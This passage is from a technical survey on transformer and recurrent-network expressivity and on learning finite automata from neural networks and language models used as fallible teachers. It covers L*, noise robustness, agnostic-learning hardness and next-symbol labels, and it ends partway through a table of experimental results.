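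Other assumptions about attention and position give other classes of languages. Real transformers usually add a code for the position to each symbol's vector. Yang and colleagues showed that hard attention with a periodic code, made of sine waves with rational frequencies, recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can decide. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, found that soft attention with a fixed number of bits and no position code recognises exactly the languages whose smallest DFA never returns to a state after leaving it.

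| Attention | Position code | A language it can recognise | A language it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | none | (ab)* | (aa)* |
| Hard | periodic | (aa)* | Parity |
| Soft, fixed precision | none | strings that contain an a | strings that end in an a |

Mod-3 lies outside all three classes. A positional encoding that repeats every three positions would let a transformer recognise the strings of 1s whose length is divisible by three. It does not help with the full language, because 0s can appear anywhere among the 1s, so position no longer gives the count.

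Li and Cotterell also trained transformers that met their assumptions, on strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On Parity, the best of 15 transformer runs scored 52.1%, while LSTMs scored 100% in every run. For each of the five test languages inside the predicted class, at least one transformer scored 100%. The transformers that Hong and colleagues trained also failed to count modulo 2 or 3.

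The limit depends on how the model does arithmetic. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) does not specify when the transformer rounds, and the limit it proves for fixed-precision classifiers is much looser: a logic that can count positions and take remainders. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that theorists often let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the string's length, which is enough to store a count. Yang and colleagues cite a soft-attention construction that computes Parity, but add that transformers don't learn Parity in practice. Chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers, also adds power, but a model with a constant number of bits stays within AC0 if the number of intermediate steps grows only logarithmically.

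So for a fixed-precision transformer that answers directly, the safer assumption is that it errs on mod-3 somewhere.

### Small transformers with enormous automata

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that hard-attention transformers can describe some languages far more compactly than DFAs can, although these transformers look weaker than recurrent networks, which can recognise every regular language. For a number N, they construct a transformer whose size is polynomial in N, while the smallest equivalent DFA has more than 2^(2^N) states.

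The first stage builds a transformer that checks whether a string counts in binary. For N = 4, the string has the form 0000a#0001b#0010a# and so on up to 1111, with one letter after each number. At each #, the transformer collects the four bits of the preceding number and selects the nearest earlier #. It then checks that this number is one more than the previous number. The work grows polynomially with N, but the shortest accepted string has 2^N blocks.

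In the second stage the count starts again whenever it reaches its maximum, so the string becomes a sequence of rows of 2^N blocks. The binary number in a block now serves as a column address. The score is highest for earlier blocks with the same address, and ties go to the rightmost, so the transformer can compare each block with the one directly above it. This is enough to check a step-by-step record of a machine at work, where each row is the machine's memory after one step. The machine they choose counts from zero to the largest number with 2^N binary digits. The transformer accepts only a complete record of this count, which has at least 2^(2^N) rows:

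| N | Digits in the counter | Minimum rows in an accepted string |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^308 |

A DFA needs more states than its shortest accepted string has symbols. If that string visited a state twice, cutting out the part between the two visits would give a shorter accepted string. The DFA therefore grows doubly exponentially with N. A recurrent network for the same language needs a state vector of at least 2^N bits, because the vector's 2^(kD) possible values must be at least as many as the DFA's states. For N = 30 that is about a billion bits.

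A transformer can be converted into an exact automaton that is at most doubly exponentially larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that every number in the transformer's computation fits in polynomially many bits. Attention scores could in principle make the numbers grow faster, but the model uses a score only to choose a position and never passes it to the next layer. There are therefore at most exponentially many possible values, and a formula in linear temporal logic, which describes relations between earlier and later positions, can specify which values occur where. This formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer, and the standard conversion from formula to automaton adds another exponential. Anyone with the weights can therefore compute an exact DFA in principle.

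### The cost of an exact check

With open weights, answering an equivalence query might take less computation than building the network's automaton from scratch, because the query concerns only one proposed DFA. For hard-attention transformers, answering it can still be infeasible.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a transformer accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory exponential in the input size, and the EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. The proof uses the same kind of record. A small transformer can accept exactly the correct records of a successful computation that uses exponential memory, so deciding whether the transformer accepts any string means deciding whether that computation succeeds. This result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally, unlike the NP-hardness results, which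 rely on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP.

For these languages, the first hypothesis of L* is the one-state machine that rejects everything, so its first equivalence query is already the emptiness problem. Deciding whether two transformers are equivalent is also EXPSPACE-complete, whereas deciding whether two DFAs are equivalent takes polynomial time.

An even stronger negative result holds for recurrent networks. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent network with ReLU units assigns the same weight to every string as a given probabilistic automaton. These weights are like the probabilities a language model assigns to strings. A probabilistic automaton has transitions that carry probabilities, and a ReLU unit outputs the larger of zero and its input.

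The proof starts from an older construction that stores a stack of bits in one number. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64, and simple arithmetic adds or removes the top bit. Two such stacks are enough to simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that runs a chosen program while reading a string of a's, one step per symbol. One unit stays at zero until the program halts, and while it is zero the network gives probability one half to another a and one half to stopping, as does a particular one-state automaton. When the program halts, the probabilities change. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly if the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program does.

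The stack simulation needs unlimited precision, but every recurrent network in a fixed number format is a finite automaton. Each bit on the stack uses two binary digits, so a longer stack needs numbers with more digits. A 16-bit unit can hold only about eight bits of the stack, and the simulation fails beyond that. If a network with D units of k bits differs from an n-state automaton at all, it differs on some string of fewer than n + 2^(kD) symbols, so searching all strings below that length would settle whether the two are equivalent. For 64 units of 16 bits, the search could have to reach strings of about 10^308 symbols, so it is possible in principle but impractical.

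Marzouk and de la Higuera also considered easier versions of the comparison. If the network's weights form a valid probability distribution, an algorithm can decide whether the two models' probabilities for any string differ by more than a given c. It compares the models string by string until the strings checked have total probability at least 1 − c under each model. Every remaining string then has probability at most c under both, so the models can't differ on it by more than c. But the same question restricted to strings up to a given length is NP-hard.

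The proof encodes a logical formula whose clauses each list three conditions, any one of which satisfies the clause. Each binary string of a given length stands for an assignment of true and false to the formula's variables. The probabilistic automaton picks a clause at random and gives the string extra probability if it satisfies that clause. The network gives all strings of the same length the same probability. With the suggested parameter, a string that satisfies every clause is four times as probable under the automaton as under the network, and one that satisfies half of them is two and a half times as probable. Finding the largest difference between the two probabilities therefore shows whether the formula can be satisfied.

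The network in this proof has two units and needs very few bits, so the hardness survives finite precision. The hardness comes from the automaton, which makes random choices that its input doesn't reveal. A deterministic probabilistic automaton makes no such choices, so a program could quickly find its largest difference from this particular network by computing the most and least likely string of each length. The theorem therefore shows a difficulty in comparing networks with nondeterministic automata, but it gives little information about checking a deterministic one.

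### Do trained networks escape these results?

All of these proofs use machines designed to be difficult. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether training can produce such compact transformers. They suggest looking for restricted transformers that can't hold large counters and may be easier to verify. For instance, if every attention layer looks only at earlier positions and breaks ties to the left, the complexity of checking emptiness drops to nondeterministic exponential time, though no efficient algorithm is known for that class either.

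The doubly exponential family also needs strings longer than any current model could read. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 symbols as an example of a real model's maximum input, but even for N = 4 the shortest accepted string has more than six million symbols. This objection applies to that family but not to the 64th-symbol language. Any two different strings of 64 symbols can be distinguished by appending the same ending of at most 63 symbols to both, so all 2^64 states matter on inputs of up to 127 symbols. Remembering recent symbols is also ordinary for a sequence model.

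Hard attention is also an idealisation. Yang and colleagues say their results do not cover soft attention, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the compactness of fixed-precision soft-attention transformers to future work. But a large automaton does not require hard attention. Suppose an alphabet consists of 32 pairs of symbols, and a string is accepted if, for every pair, either both symbols occur in it or neither does. The smallest DFA must record which of the 64 symbols have occurred, so it has 2^64 states. Because the set of recorded symbols can only grow, the DFA never returns to a state it has left, so the language is in the class that Li and Cotterell found for soft attention. The formula that describes the language has only 32 short parts.

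Settling for approximate agreement instead of exact equality is more promising, because the number of random samples needed to estimate agreement doesn't depend on the network's size or on access to its weights. But sampling can't guarantee that a small DFA with, say, 99% agreement exists. Whether one does depends on the input distribution.

The 64th-symbol language shows both outcomes. If every string has exactly 127 symbols, the symbol that decides membership is always the 64th, and a DFA with 66 states is always right. If the length is equally likely to be anything from 64 to 127 and the bits are random, the deciding symbol could be any of the first 64. A DFA with a thousand states can store only about ten bits of information about those 64 symbols, so a standard bound from information theory limits its accuracy to about 73%. A million states raise the limit only to about 82%.

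## Networks that err or are not regular as teachers

The automaton that exactly describes a network can be enormous even if the network makes no mistakes. Mistakes enlarge it further and make it unclear which language the learner should recover.

### One wrong answer

Suppose a network classifies every string correctly for the mod-3 language except the string of ten 0s, which it wrongly rejects. The smallest DFA for the network's language then has 14 states instead of three.

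If a string x is not a prefix of the bad string w, no ending turns x into w, so x has the same residual language as in mod-3. These strings form three classes, one for each remainder, represented by 111, 1 and 11. If x is one of the 11 prefixes of w, from λ to w itself, exactly one ending turns it into w, and the network's residual language for x differs from the mod-3 one only in that ending. For the prefix of length i, the ending has 10 − i symbols, so each prefix has a different ending and forms a class of its own. This gives 11 + 3 = 14 classes in total.

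The state count is the same for any bad string of ten symbols. The residual languages of two different remainders differ on infinitely many endings, so changing one ending in each can't make them equal. The language stays regular after any finite set of errors, and its DFA needs at most n states plus one for each different prefix of a bad string. Errors that follow a pattern add fewer states. If a network is wrong on all 1,024 strings of ten symbols, the DFA needs only 33 states, because it has to track only the remainder and the length up to ten.

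L* handles the single error badly. Rivest and Schapire's version first reaches the three-state mod-3 machine, since its table contains no string longer than four symbols. Suppose the teacher then returns the string of ten 0s. The counterexample analysis adds 0 as an access string, and the new hypothesis has four states but still accepts exactly the mod-3 language. The teacher returns the same string nine times in all, for hypotheses of three to eleven states. Then the string of ten 0s itself enters the table, and the next hypothesis has 13 states. It rejects ten 0s, but it also rejects 111 followed by ten 0s and infinitely many other strings that the network rightly accepts. It wrongly rejects about one in 6,000 random 100-bit strings, while the three-state machine is right about every 100-bit string. One more counterexample produces the 14-state machine.

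We can't tell from the network's answers whether its rejection of ten 0s is a mistake or part of the intended rule, because they would be the same if a developer had blocked that string on purpose. Calling it a mistake requires a further assumption, usually that the intended automaton is small. That assumption looks reasonable here, since the 14-state machine has 28 transitions, while the three-state machine has six plus one listed exception. But the same assumption would lead us to discard the 40-symbol limit of the earlier 118-state classifier, even if its developers wanted that limit.

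### Answers that vary and answers that don't

Wrong answers do little harm if errors occur independently each time the learner repeats a query. Yasubumi Sakakibara proposed a model of this kind in 1991, which Angluin and Slonim (1994) describe in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*. The learner can repeat each query and take a majority vote. If each answer is wrong with probability η < 1/2, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a majority of k answers is wrong to e^(−2k(1/2 − η)²). With η = 0.1, 37 answers per query bring this below one in 100,000, so a learner can ask a thousand different questions and obtain correct majority answers to all of them with probability above 99%.

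Choosing the number of repeats is harder in practice, because one wrong majority can make L* fail and every repeat takes time. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets the learner recover from mistakes. The method keeps all observations in a tree outside the learner. When a new answer contradicts an old one, the method updates the tree and restarts the learner, which rebuilds its table from the stored observations without running the system again. At the end, the method returns the hypothesis that came up most often. In tests on 36 models of real systems with 4 to 66 states, under simulated noise in the inputs or outputs, it found the correct model in 95.5% of runs, against 79.5% for majority voting alone.

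A deterministic classifier gives the same answer all 37 times a query is repeated, so it never produces a conflict and neither method can correct it. A language model that samples its answers has both problems. Chen and colleagues call an error persistent if the model answers wrongly more than half the time, because a majority vote then gives the wrong answer. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, 30 times about each of a set of binary strings from a divisible-by-3 language. For several strings, it gave the wrong answer more often than the right one.

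Persistent errors are easier to handle if the teacher gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Angluin and Slonim studied a teacher that cannot answer a random subset of the membership queries but answers equivalence queries correctly. Their algorithm learns monotone DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs of unnegated variables. Even if half of the membership queries are expected to go unanswered, it identifies a formula with m terms and v variables after an expected number of queries that grows as mv². Learning from equivalence queries alone would take exponential time.

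_L*LM_ (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) allows a language model to answer "unsure", but its experiments with L* treat that answer as "no", which turns an omission back into an error. If a model were unsure about 1101, the learner would record a rejection, the same error that earlier gave the mod-3 hypothesis a wrong transition.

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, let an adversary choose which membership queries get wrong answers. DFAs remain learnable in polynomial time if equivalence queries get correct answers and the time may also grow with the size of the list of wrongly answered strings. For DFAs the reason is the count from the one-error example:

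1. The learner runs L* on the answers it gets. These answers describe the intended language with a finite number of errors, so they describe a regular language with at most n + P states, where P is the number of different prefixes of the bad strings.
2. L* can therefore submit at most n + P hypotheses before it finds a correct one or receives a counterexample that contradicts the membership answer for the same string.
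3. The counterexample is right, so the learner overwrites the wrong answer and starts again. It can do this only once for each bad string.

This guarantee is about the intended language, which is unusual among the results for fallible teachers, and it comes from the correct equivalence queries. Testing the network can't replace these queries, because a test on the string of ten 0s would return the network's own wrong label. The method suits a target that someone can check by other means, such as a simulator.

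The method also needs the teacher to answer only a small number of strings wrongly. If the teacher errs on a fixed share of all strings, there are infinitely many wrong answers, and longer counterexamples lead the learner to query more of them. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024), in *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, tested the method on the language of strings with more than three a's and more than two b's. As the counterexamples got longer, the number of errors grew exponentially, even after the number of queries had levelled off. When the learner gets stuck, they fit a second automaton to a sample of the stored answers by state merging, then use it to correct the stored membership answers.

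### When no automaton fits

With exact equivalence queries, L* never stops on a non-regular language. With random checks it may, and the language of strings with as many a's as b's shows what it can hope for. On random strings of exactly 100 symbols, the earlier machines that track the surplus of a's within a fixed range have the following errors:

| States | Range of the surplus | Error |
|---|---|---|
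| 1 | none; rejects everything | 8.0% |
| 12 | −5 to 5 | 6.9% |
| 22 | −10 to 10 | 1.4% |
| 24 | −11 to 11 | 0.9% |
| 32 | −15 to 15 | 0.09% |

With a tolerance of 10%, a learner that tests its hypotheses on such strings is likely to accept the one-state machine. With a tolerance of 1%, it needs something like the 24-state machine, though L* may build other automata on the way. If the learner stops, the earlier guarantee about its error on the test distribution still holds, because the sampling argument doesn't assume regularity. The rows of its table still give a lower bound on the number of states needed for the network's language, but not for the intended language, which may need only three.

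The learner may never stop, even if some automaton approximates the network closely. Suppose a network agrees with a 40-state DFA on all but 0.1% of strings, and the errors have no pattern. With ε = δ = 0.005, the check in round 40 uses about 6,700 strings, because each check has to be larger than the one before it. The DFA's error rate is only a fifth of ε, yet it passes this check only about once in 850 attempts. The learner almost always finds one of the network's errors, treats it as a counterexample, and adds a state. So anyone who runs L* on a real network has to limit the number of rounds or states, as Mayr and Yovine's bounded L* does.

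### Random errors and structured errors

An automaton extracted from a flawed network could be closer to the intended language than the network is. A small DFA has too few states to record scattered errors, so it might leave them out. Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in _Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise_, and the journal version by Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) extends the experiments.

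The researchers generated random DFAs with 20 to 60 states and 3 to 20 symbols, and corrupted each one to get a noisy device. A learner then extracted an automaton from the device with the Kearns–Vazirani algorithm and random checks, on strings with an average length of 99. They stopped it after 250 rounds at the latest. They corrupted the DFAs in several ways:

- **Noisy output:** the device flips the verdict on each string with a small probability, once and for all.
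- **Noisy input:** the device changes each symbol with a small probability before the DFA reads the string. The resulting verdict is again permanent.
- **Counter:** the device also accepts every string on which a counter ends at zero or below. Each symbol changes the counter by a fixed amount.

The journal version reports these distances, where distance means the share of random strings on which two languages differ:

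| Noise | Noisy device to original DFA | Learned automaton to original DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1% | 12.6% |
| Output | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| Output | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Input | 4.0% | 21.5% |
| Input | 0.079% | 0.002% |
| Counter | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Counter | 0.025% | 0.035% |

When random noise is rare, the learned automaton is much closer to the original DFA than the queried device is. At an output noise of 0.1%, the learner removes about 94% of the error. Above roughly 0.25%, it increases the error, because too many of the answers it uses to build transitions are wrong. With the counter, the learned automaton is further from the original than the device is at every noise level. It is usually closer to the device than to the original, so the learner has picked up part of the corruption.

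Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to structure. They prove that randomly flipping verdicts almost surely produces a language that no program can list, so no automaton can capture the errors. A counter, however, follows a rule that a DFA can imitate over a limited range, and the learner imitates it.

They also tested a fourth corruption, in which a protocol forbids every string that begins with a certain sequence but the device accepts half of those strings at random. The learned automata were only modestly closer to the original protocol than to one that allows all the forbidden strings.

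The learned automata were on average about twice the size of the originals, because the checks rarely passed and the learner kept adding states until it reached the limit. The researchers therefore saved the hypothesis every ten rounds and returned the smallest one that almost agreed with the last. At an output noise of 0.1%, this cut the average from 67 states to 45 with about the same accuracy. At the same noise level, the error fell by a factor of about nine to eleven when the test strings had average lengths of 99 and 199, but only about two when the average length was 9 or 999.

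Whether these results carry over to trained networks depends on which kind of noise a network's errors resemble. A network's language is computable, so its errors can't be random in the sense of the theorem, though they could look random to a small automaton. The cases in earlier sections look more like the counter. The taxi model failed in situations that were rare in training, and the simplified transformers got mod-3 wrong on every long run of 1s with the same remainder. Ye and colleagues leave the test on recurrent networks to future work.

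### The best automaton of a given size

If no small automaton matches the network exactly, the natural goal is to find the most accurate one of a given size. Let opt(n) be the lowest error that any DFA with at most n states achieves on strings drawn from a distribution D and labeled by the network. An agnostic learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most opt(n) + ε. For the network that rejects ten 0s, opt(3) on random ten-symbol strings is at most 1/1,024 and opt(14) is zero.

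Random examples also contain enough information to find a ten-state DFA whose error is within ε of the lowest any ten-state DFA can achieve. If a sample is large enough to estimate every ten-state DFA's error to within ε/2, the DFA with the fewest mistakes on the sample meets this standard. For ε = δ = 0.01 over two symbols, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 1.2 million strings, compared with 5,800 when some ten-state DFA makes no errors.

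L* is not an agnostic learner. With 1% output noise, each noisy device agreed with the original DFA, which had at most 60 states, on about 99% of strings. Ye and colleagues' learner returned automata that disagreed with the device on 13% of strings, and in a similar experiment the returned automata had 183 states on average.

A better algorithm can't close this gap in general. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that if an efficient agnostic learner for some class works for every distribution with the help of membership queries, then one also exists without them. A short argument shows why queries add so little:

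1. Take a learner that uses queries and runs in time T. Draw a sample of labelled strings from D, much larger than T/ε².
2. Run the learner on an artificial problem in which only the strings in the sample have any probability, all of them equally.
3. If the learner queries a string in the sample, return its label. For any other string, answer "no". An agnostic learner has to cope with any labelling, and strings of probability zero don't affect the error, so these answers are legitimate.
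4. The learner returns a hypothesis that is nearly as good on the sample as the best in the class. It had time to write down at most T bits, and there are too few hypotheses of that length for one to do well on such a large sample by luck and badly on D.

For DFAs, this means that if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a nearly best n-state automaton for every network and every distribution, even if it can query the network on any input. An efficient agnostic learner with queries would yield one without queries, which would learn every small DFA from random examples. Kearns and Valiant showed that such a learner could break RSA. L* avoids this cryptographic barrier because it assumes that the network's language has a small exact DFA.

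The proof depends on being free to choose the distribution, since step 2 moves all the probability to the sample. When the distribution is fixed and known, queries can help. Feldman gave an example for uniformly random strings that rests on a standard cryptographic assumption. An older example is the family of rules that accept a string of fixed length ℓ if the number of 1s at a secret set of positions is odd. Each rule has a DFA with about 2ℓ states. In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published an algorithm that uses polynomially many queries to find every rule in this family that predicts a black box noticeably better than chance. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that does the same from random examples. Feldman's theorem doesn't settle whether queries make it easy to find the best n-state DFA of any kind for uniformly random strings.

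### Weighting errors by confidence

Most classifiers output a confidence with each label, and low confidence may mark the labels to distrust. *Learning DFAs from Confidence Oracles* (Wu, 2020) assumes that each string has a score between −1 and 1, whose sign gives the label and whose absolute value gives the confidence. The task is to find the smallest DFA for which the confidences of all the strings it labels differently sum to at most a tolerance η. If the confidences of all strings sum to 1, this sum is the DFA's error under the distribution in which each string's probability is its confidence.

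For the network that rejects ten 0s, the tolerance η determines whether the error counts. Suppose the total confidence falls by a tenth with each extra symbol and strings of the same length share it equally. The string of ten 0s then has a confidence of about 0.000034. With η = 0.0001 the mod-3 machine is acceptable, but with η = 0.000001 the learner has to find a larger automaton that agrees with the network on that string. The tolerance can only exclude errors on strings with low confidence, and a network can also assign high confidence to strings it gets wrong.

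Finding the smallest such DFA is NP-hard, because when the confidence is zero outside a finite list of strings and η is smaller than any confidence on the list, the task becomes finding the smallest DFA consistent with the list. Wu gives a polynomial-time algorithm that never returns more states than necessary, but the guaranteed cost can exceed η by a factor exponential in the number of states. The alternative is a general-purpose solver, but its solving time grew at least exponentially with n on languages that count 1s modulo n, the family that includes the mod-3 language.

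### Asking about states instead of strings

Repeating a query doesn't correct a persistent error, but a learner can average over many strings that bear on the same state. If two prefixes lead to the same state, they should get the same answer on every ending. Each ending produces new strings, so if errors occur independently at random on each string, they are independent across endings. This makes it possible to learn DFAs in polynomial time from membership queries on uniformly random strings, with any fixed error rate below one half.

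CAPAL, a 2026 algorithm by Chen and colleagues, uses the same idea. If each verdict is wrong with probability η, two prefixes that lead to the same state still disagree on a share 2η(1 − η) of endings, those where exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. CAPAL estimates this share, adds a margin for sampling error, and treats two prefixes as different only if they disagree more often than that.

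With η = 0.1 and 100 random endings, two mod-3 prefixes with the same remainder disagree on about 18 endings. Prefixes with different remainders disagree on about 61, since two thirds of all endings would separate them without noise. A threshold of about 32 reliably distinguishes the two cases. The test is useless for the classifier that accepts only one 40-symbol string, because two prefixes differ on at most two endings and the noise hides the difference.

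CAPAL's correctness theorem therefore also assumes that equivalence queries about the intended language are always answered correctly. In experiments where these queries were made to miss existing counterexamples up to 10% of the time, the learner still found the right DFA in most runs, typically 80% to 95%.

In a test of the method, GPT-4o answered membership queries about languages described in plain English, while the true DFA answered the equivalence queries. The last three columns give the share of languages that each algorithm learned exactly. "Overwriting" is the method that replaces wrong answers with counterexamples.

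| How GPT-4o answered | Wrong answers | L* | Overwriting | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7% | 11% | 25% |
| With reasoning and contrasting examples | 4.7% | 54% | 71% | 82% |
| Through a program it wrote once | 1.3% | 68% | 79% | 93% |

The paper describes a collection of 200 languages, but all the reported shares are multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from only 28 languages. If so, a difference of one or two languages between algorithms would mean little, but CAPAL's lead over L* is larger than that in every row.

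In the last row, GPT-4o wrote a program from the description, and the program answered every membership query. This method gave the fewest wrong answers and called the model only once. But a bug in a program usually affects a whole family of strings, so the remaining errors are likely to be structured, like those of the counter. The equivalence queries exposed these errors in the experiment. Without those queries, L* would have learned the buggy program's language.

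## Language models as teachers: next symbols, probabilities and prompted generation

Besides accepting or rejecting a finished string, a language model can supply next-symbol labels and generate an ending for any prefix the learner chooses. Bhattamishra and colleagues worked out what the labels and the endings each add to a learner's power.

### Next-symbol labels

The next-symbol labels for a string in the language record whether each prefix is itself in the language and, for each symbol, whether some accepted string continues the prefix with that symbol. A string of ℓ symbols over an alphabet of s symbols has (s + 1)(ℓ + 1) of these yes-or-no labels. The mod-3 string 10110 has 18. The twelve labels for the symbols 0 and 1 are all "yes", because any prefix can be extended until its number of 1s is a multiple of three. The six labels for whether each prefix is in the language are yes, no,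 no, no, yes, yes. A hypothesis counts as right about a string only if it gets every label right, so random guessing would almost never succeed.

The labels come from the model's probabilities and its sampling rule. In their main experiments, Bhattamishra and colleagues used min-p sampling, which keeps every symbol whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely symbol's. In the example from the first section, the most likely symbol after 11 has probability 0.50. With a fraction of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.025, so the rule drops the end symbol, which has probability 0.01. After 111 the cut-off is 0.02, and the rule keeps all three symbols. Both sets of labels are correct for mod-3.

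The rule shows which symbols the model may write next, while the definition depends on whether those symbols can lead to an accepted string. The two agree if generation always ends eventually. GPT-2 did not meet this condition when writing numbers under constraints, because about 43% of its probability went to dead ends.

### Why positive examples become sufficient

Without labels, as in Gold's model, no sample from 1* can refute the hypothesis "all binary strings". Labels marking where a string may stop don't help, since every prefix of a string of 1s belongs to both languages. The next-symbol labels on the empty string are enough to refute the hypothesis, because they show that no string in the target language starts with 0.

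The same thing works for any two different regular languages if the target language contains at least one string. Let z be a string on which a rival DFA and the target disagree.

- If the target contains z, then z is a positive example and the rival gets its last stopping label wrong.
- If the target rejects z but some ending s completes it, then zs is a positive example, and the rival gets the stopping label at z wrong.
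- If the target rejects z and no ending completes it, go back to the last prefix of z that some ending does complete. That prefix with its ending is a positive example. The target forbids the next symbol of z there, and the rival allows it, since the rival accepts z.

Every wrong DFA therefore disagrees with the labels on some positive string. Gold's first-consistent learner, which needed an informant, now succeeds on samples from the model alone. If the target has at most n states, a finite set of strings is enough, with one string to rule out each wrong DFA with at most n states. For mod-3, the strings 0, 111, 1011 and 1101 provide the seven labels from which RPNI inferred the machine, because λ, 1 and 11 are prefixes of 111.

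The labels can also save many queries. The combination lock, a classifier that accepts a single 40-symbol string, can force a learner to make 2^40 − 1 ordinary membership queries. If each answer comes with next-symbol labels, the learner reads the first symbol of the combination from the labels after λ, queries a string that starts with that symbol to read the second, and continues this way, finishing within 41 queries.

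### Why the labels leave learning hard

Kearns and Valiant's hardness result still holds when the learner also gets the extra labels, and the proof only needs to add one bit to each string. Suppose A is a DFA that accepts some strings of exactly N bits, and learning A from random examples is infeasible. We can build a new DFA for strings of N + 1 bits that accepts every string ending in 1 and accepts u0 exactly when A accepts u.

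For any string u1, the labels before the N-th bit always allow both symbols and never allow the string to stop, whatever A is. After u, a 1 may always follow, and the label for 0 indicates whether A accepts u. That label for 0 is the only one that depends on A, out of 18 labels when N = 4. The new DFA needs at most N + 1 more states than A, mostly for a chain that handles strings A can no longer accept.

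Someone with ordinary labelled examples of A can turn each string u and its label into a fully labelled positive example by adding a 1 and writing out the labels. An efficient learner from next-symbol labels would therefore learn A, and could be used to break RSA. As with the original theorem, this holds whatever form the hypothesis takes. Bhattamishra and colleagues had argued in a 2023 workshop paper that polynomial-time learning was possible in this setting, but withdrew the claim when they published the hardness proof.

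Learning can also remain hard when membership queries return all the labels. Consider the languages of binary strings that end in a secret 40-bit string, each of which has a DFA with 41 states. Any prefix can be completed by adding the secret, so the labels for 0 and 1 are always "yes", and only the stopping labels carry information. A query of 1,000 symbols tests at most 961 candidate secrets, one for each prefix of 40 or more symbols. With about 1.1 trillion candidates, a learner may need over a billion such queries.

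A single string generated by a model of this language ends the search, because its last 40 bits are the secret.

### Generation from a chosen prefix

Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore add a generative query. The learner supplies a prefix, and the model returns a completion, sampled under its truncation rule, with labels. Their algorithm, L*nsp, first draws a set of strings from the model, starting from the empty prefix. It then builds a table as L* does and compares its hypothesis with the labels on the whole set. At the first mismatch, it constructs an ordinary counterexample, a complete string on which the model and the hypothesis differ. If the mismatch is in a stopping label, the prefix at that point is the counterexample. If it is in a next-symbol label, there are two cases.

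The learner can find a counterexample when the model does not allow a symbol that the hypothesis allows. Take the language 0\*1\*0\*1\*, whose strings have at most four blocks of repeated symbols. It contains λ, 0 and 1, so the learner's first hypothesis accepts everything. The model then generates 0101, and its labels show that 0 cannot come next. The learner searches its hypothesis for the shortest accepted string that continues 0101 with a 0, and finds 01010, which the model rejects. Sampling from the model would never have produced this string.

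When the model allows a symbol that the hypothesis forbids, the learner can find a counterexample by asking the model to complete the string. Take (10)\*, the language of repeated 10s. Neither 0 nor 1 is in it, so the first table treats both as the same rejecting state, which no symbol leaves, and the hypothesis accepts only λ. The labels after λ show that a 1 may follow, so some accepted string begins with 1, but the learner doesn't know which. It asks the model to complete 1 and might get 10, which the hypothesis rejects. This step needs generation because finding an accepted ending by membership queries alone can take exponentially many queries, as it does for the suffix languages.

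Either way, the learner processes the counterexample much as Rivest and Schapire do, adding one access string and one ending. In the second example, it adds 1 as an access string and 0 as an ending, and the table then gives the correct three-state machine. As with L*, the process stops after at most n such steps.

The theorem then follows from the same counting argument as for PAC learning. Suppose the strings that the model can generate form a regular language with an n-state DFA. The algorithm outputs a DFA in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the longest generated string. With probability at least 1 − δ, this DFA gets every label right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the strings the model generates. The sample sizes are the same as before, so about 5,800 strings are enough for ten states, two symbols and ε = δ = 0.01.

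This guarantee uses the model's own distribution, so nobody has to invent one over strings the model would never write, but it covers only strings the model generates. If the language isn't regular, the theorem gives no guarantee, and a request for a completion might never finish.

It is still not known whether a learner with equivalence queries could do without generation. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that a second kind of equivalence query, which returns an accepted string that the hypothesis rejects, would be enough. To get a completion of the prefix 1, the learner would submit the language of all strings that don't begin with 1, and the string returned would have to begin with 1.

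### Experiments on trained transformers

The tests covered eleven regular languages with 2 to 86 states: Parity, six of the Tomita languages, and four languages of balanced brackets with limited nesting depth. For each language, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next symbol, then ran the algorithm on 1 to 1,000 strings generated by the model, ten times for each sample size. The table gives the average number of states found.

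| Language | Intended states | 10 strings | 100 strings | 1,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bracket types, depth 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 bracket types, depth 4 | 32 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 3 bracket types, depth 3 | 41 | 32.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 4 bracket types, depth 3 | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Parity | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.3 |

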